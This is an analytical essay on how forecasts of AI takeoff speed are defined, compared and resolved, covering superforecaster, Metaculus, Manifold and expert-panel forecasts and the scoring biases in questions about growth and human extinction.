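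A 2022 forecasting tournament allows a rare comparison of the same people's forecasts for thresholds and outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong records on shorter-term questions. Hadshar reports their median answers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Some of these answers come from a survey after the tournament, which offered no reward for accuracy.

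| Event | Superforecasters' answer | Where they gave it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system passes four specific tests | 50% by 2060 | Tournament |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 75% by 2100 | Tournament |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 2.75% by 2100 | Tournament |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 | Survey |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | Survey |
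| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 3% by 2100 | Survey |

The superforecasters thought AGI would probably arrive this century, but gave less than a 3% chance that world growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2100. Their growth forecast is close to what Barnett calls "no takeoff". Their predictions therefore depend heavily on whether the definition uses the arrival of AGI or economic growth.

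Some of the survey's forecasts are inconsistent. The superforecasters' median probability of 15% growth was higher for 2070 than for 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The AI experts were even less consistent, with a median probability of 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. The wording may explain this. The 2070 question used 15% growth as the definition of "transformative AI", while the 2100 question asked only about growth. People seem to have found the same growth more plausible when they thought of it as transformative AI.

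Forecasters also disagree when they use the same kind of definition. Metaculus forecasters expected world output to grow 25% within a few years of AGI, while the superforecasters thought 15% growth was very unlikely. Since both groups were forecasting world output, most of this disagreement is about how AI will affect the economy.

### Comparisons with different starting events

It is tempting to line up all these figures as estimates of one quantity, but the intervals start and end at different events.

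| Forecast | Starts with | Ends with | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weak AGI | AI that matches the best humans at any task | 28 months |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | AI far beyond the best humans | 60% within 3 years |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 4 years |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI that equals a typical person in most professions | AI that greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
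| Metaculus, July 2026 | AGI | 25% growth in world output | 3.4 years |

Metaculus's interval for superintelligence starts with weak AGI, while its interval for rapid growth starts with AGI. If "AGI" means the stricter system that Metaculus expected in November 2030, the first year of 25% growth would come around March 2034, about four years after superintelligence in January 2030. The gap would be only about a year if both intervals started at the same time.

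Lifland's forecast looks similar to the one on Metaculus, but its endpoint requires much more advanced AI. If weak AGI and the Automated Coder arrived at about the same time, Lifland would be predicting a considerably faster takeoff than Metaculus.

The researchers gave a 41–60% chance that technological progress would become ten times faster within five years, counting from an even later point, when AI does nearly all research and development. Someone could give that a high probability and still expect the transition from human-level AI to take decades, because AI might reach human level long before it did most of the research.

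These problems are smaller when forecasters all assume the same starting event. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted the effects of AI under several hypothetical scenarios. A survey this small is better for finding out why forecasters disagree than for estimating takeoff speed.

### Letting people decide

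A forecasting question also needs someone or something to settle it. The 2022 tournament relied on Bostrom's opinion to decide whether AGI existed. An expert can recognise a system that passes tests without being generally capable, and can consider abilities that nobody thought to test. But forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as AI progress, and those standards could change. If a question runs to 2100, its writers also have to assume that the judge will still be alive, or name a replacement.

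Debate made the superforecasters agree more on this question. The spread of their answers fell by 42% during the tournament. The spread among the AI experts more than tripled, but only five of them answered the question.

The tournament used "reciprocal scoring" for long-term questions because rewards couldn't be delayed until 2100. This method rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. It gives them a reason to think carefully now, but they can score well by making the same mistake as everyone else.

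In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each description as the best match for actual progress at the end of 2030. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the institute had reported such predictions as the probability of each scenario. The institute later corrected its wording.

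Two forecasters could both answer 23% for different reasons. One might be certain that progress will be slow by any sensible standard, but predict that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The other might think there is a 23% chance of a change so obvious that every panellist calls it rapid.

The prediction market Manifold settles one question about takeoff by polling its users. It counts the time from the first month when more users say that AGI exists than say it doesn't to the first month when the same is true of superintelligence. The polls define neither term, except that the system needn't be able to act in the physical world. This method will settle the question if both majorities appear, but it measures how quickly users change their minds, and one impressive product could produce both majorities within weeks.

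Specific tests don't remove the need for judgement either. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the system that passes Metaculus's tests for general AI not being general enough for the market's author to call it AGI. If they are right, a takeoff measured from the date it passes would start too early.

### Waiting for the figures

Even a question about output can be hard to settle, because annual statistics may not show a doubling. Suppose world output runs at a steady rate until July 2035, doubles over the next 12 months, and then levels off. Output in calendar year 2036 would be only 68% higher than in 2035, because each annual total includes months from before or after the rise. The annual figures would therefore not show the one-year doubling in Christiano's definition. To detect it, people would need monthly or quarterly estimates of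 world output, but for many countries such estimates are poor or don't exist.

Metaculus's question about superintelligent AI may stay open until 2200, and its question about the oracle until 2300. In the meantime, people can only check forecasters on nearer events, which may provide little evidence about takeoff. When Epoch AI scored predictions about AI in 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups had disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2025.

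A condition can also prevent a forecast from being tested. Lifland and colleagues assume no "substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments restricted some training runs in 2027 and TED-AI didn't arrive, the forecasters could say the slowdown was large enough to break that condition, and their critics could disagree.

### When nobody is left to settle it

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. If forecasters are scored only on questions that someone settles, 1% is almost the best answer for their score, whatever they believe. A forecaster who thought the chance was 30% would lose points for saying so in every future where Metaculus still existed, and could not gain points in any other future. The 1% is therefore very weak evidence that the risk is low.

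The same bias affects forecasts of growth. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a four-year doubling coming first, a 20% chance to a one-year doubling coming first, and a 40% chance to AI killing everyone before either. That person's honest answer to Christiano's question is 40%. But the question can be resolved only in the 60% of futures where people survive. The four-year doubling comes first in two-thirds of those, so an answer of 67% has the best expected score. Many forecasters probably answer honestly, since few of them expect to collect points decades from now. But the 57% on Metaculus could come from people who expect a slow takeoff, or from people who expect a fast one that kills everyone before the question can be resolved.
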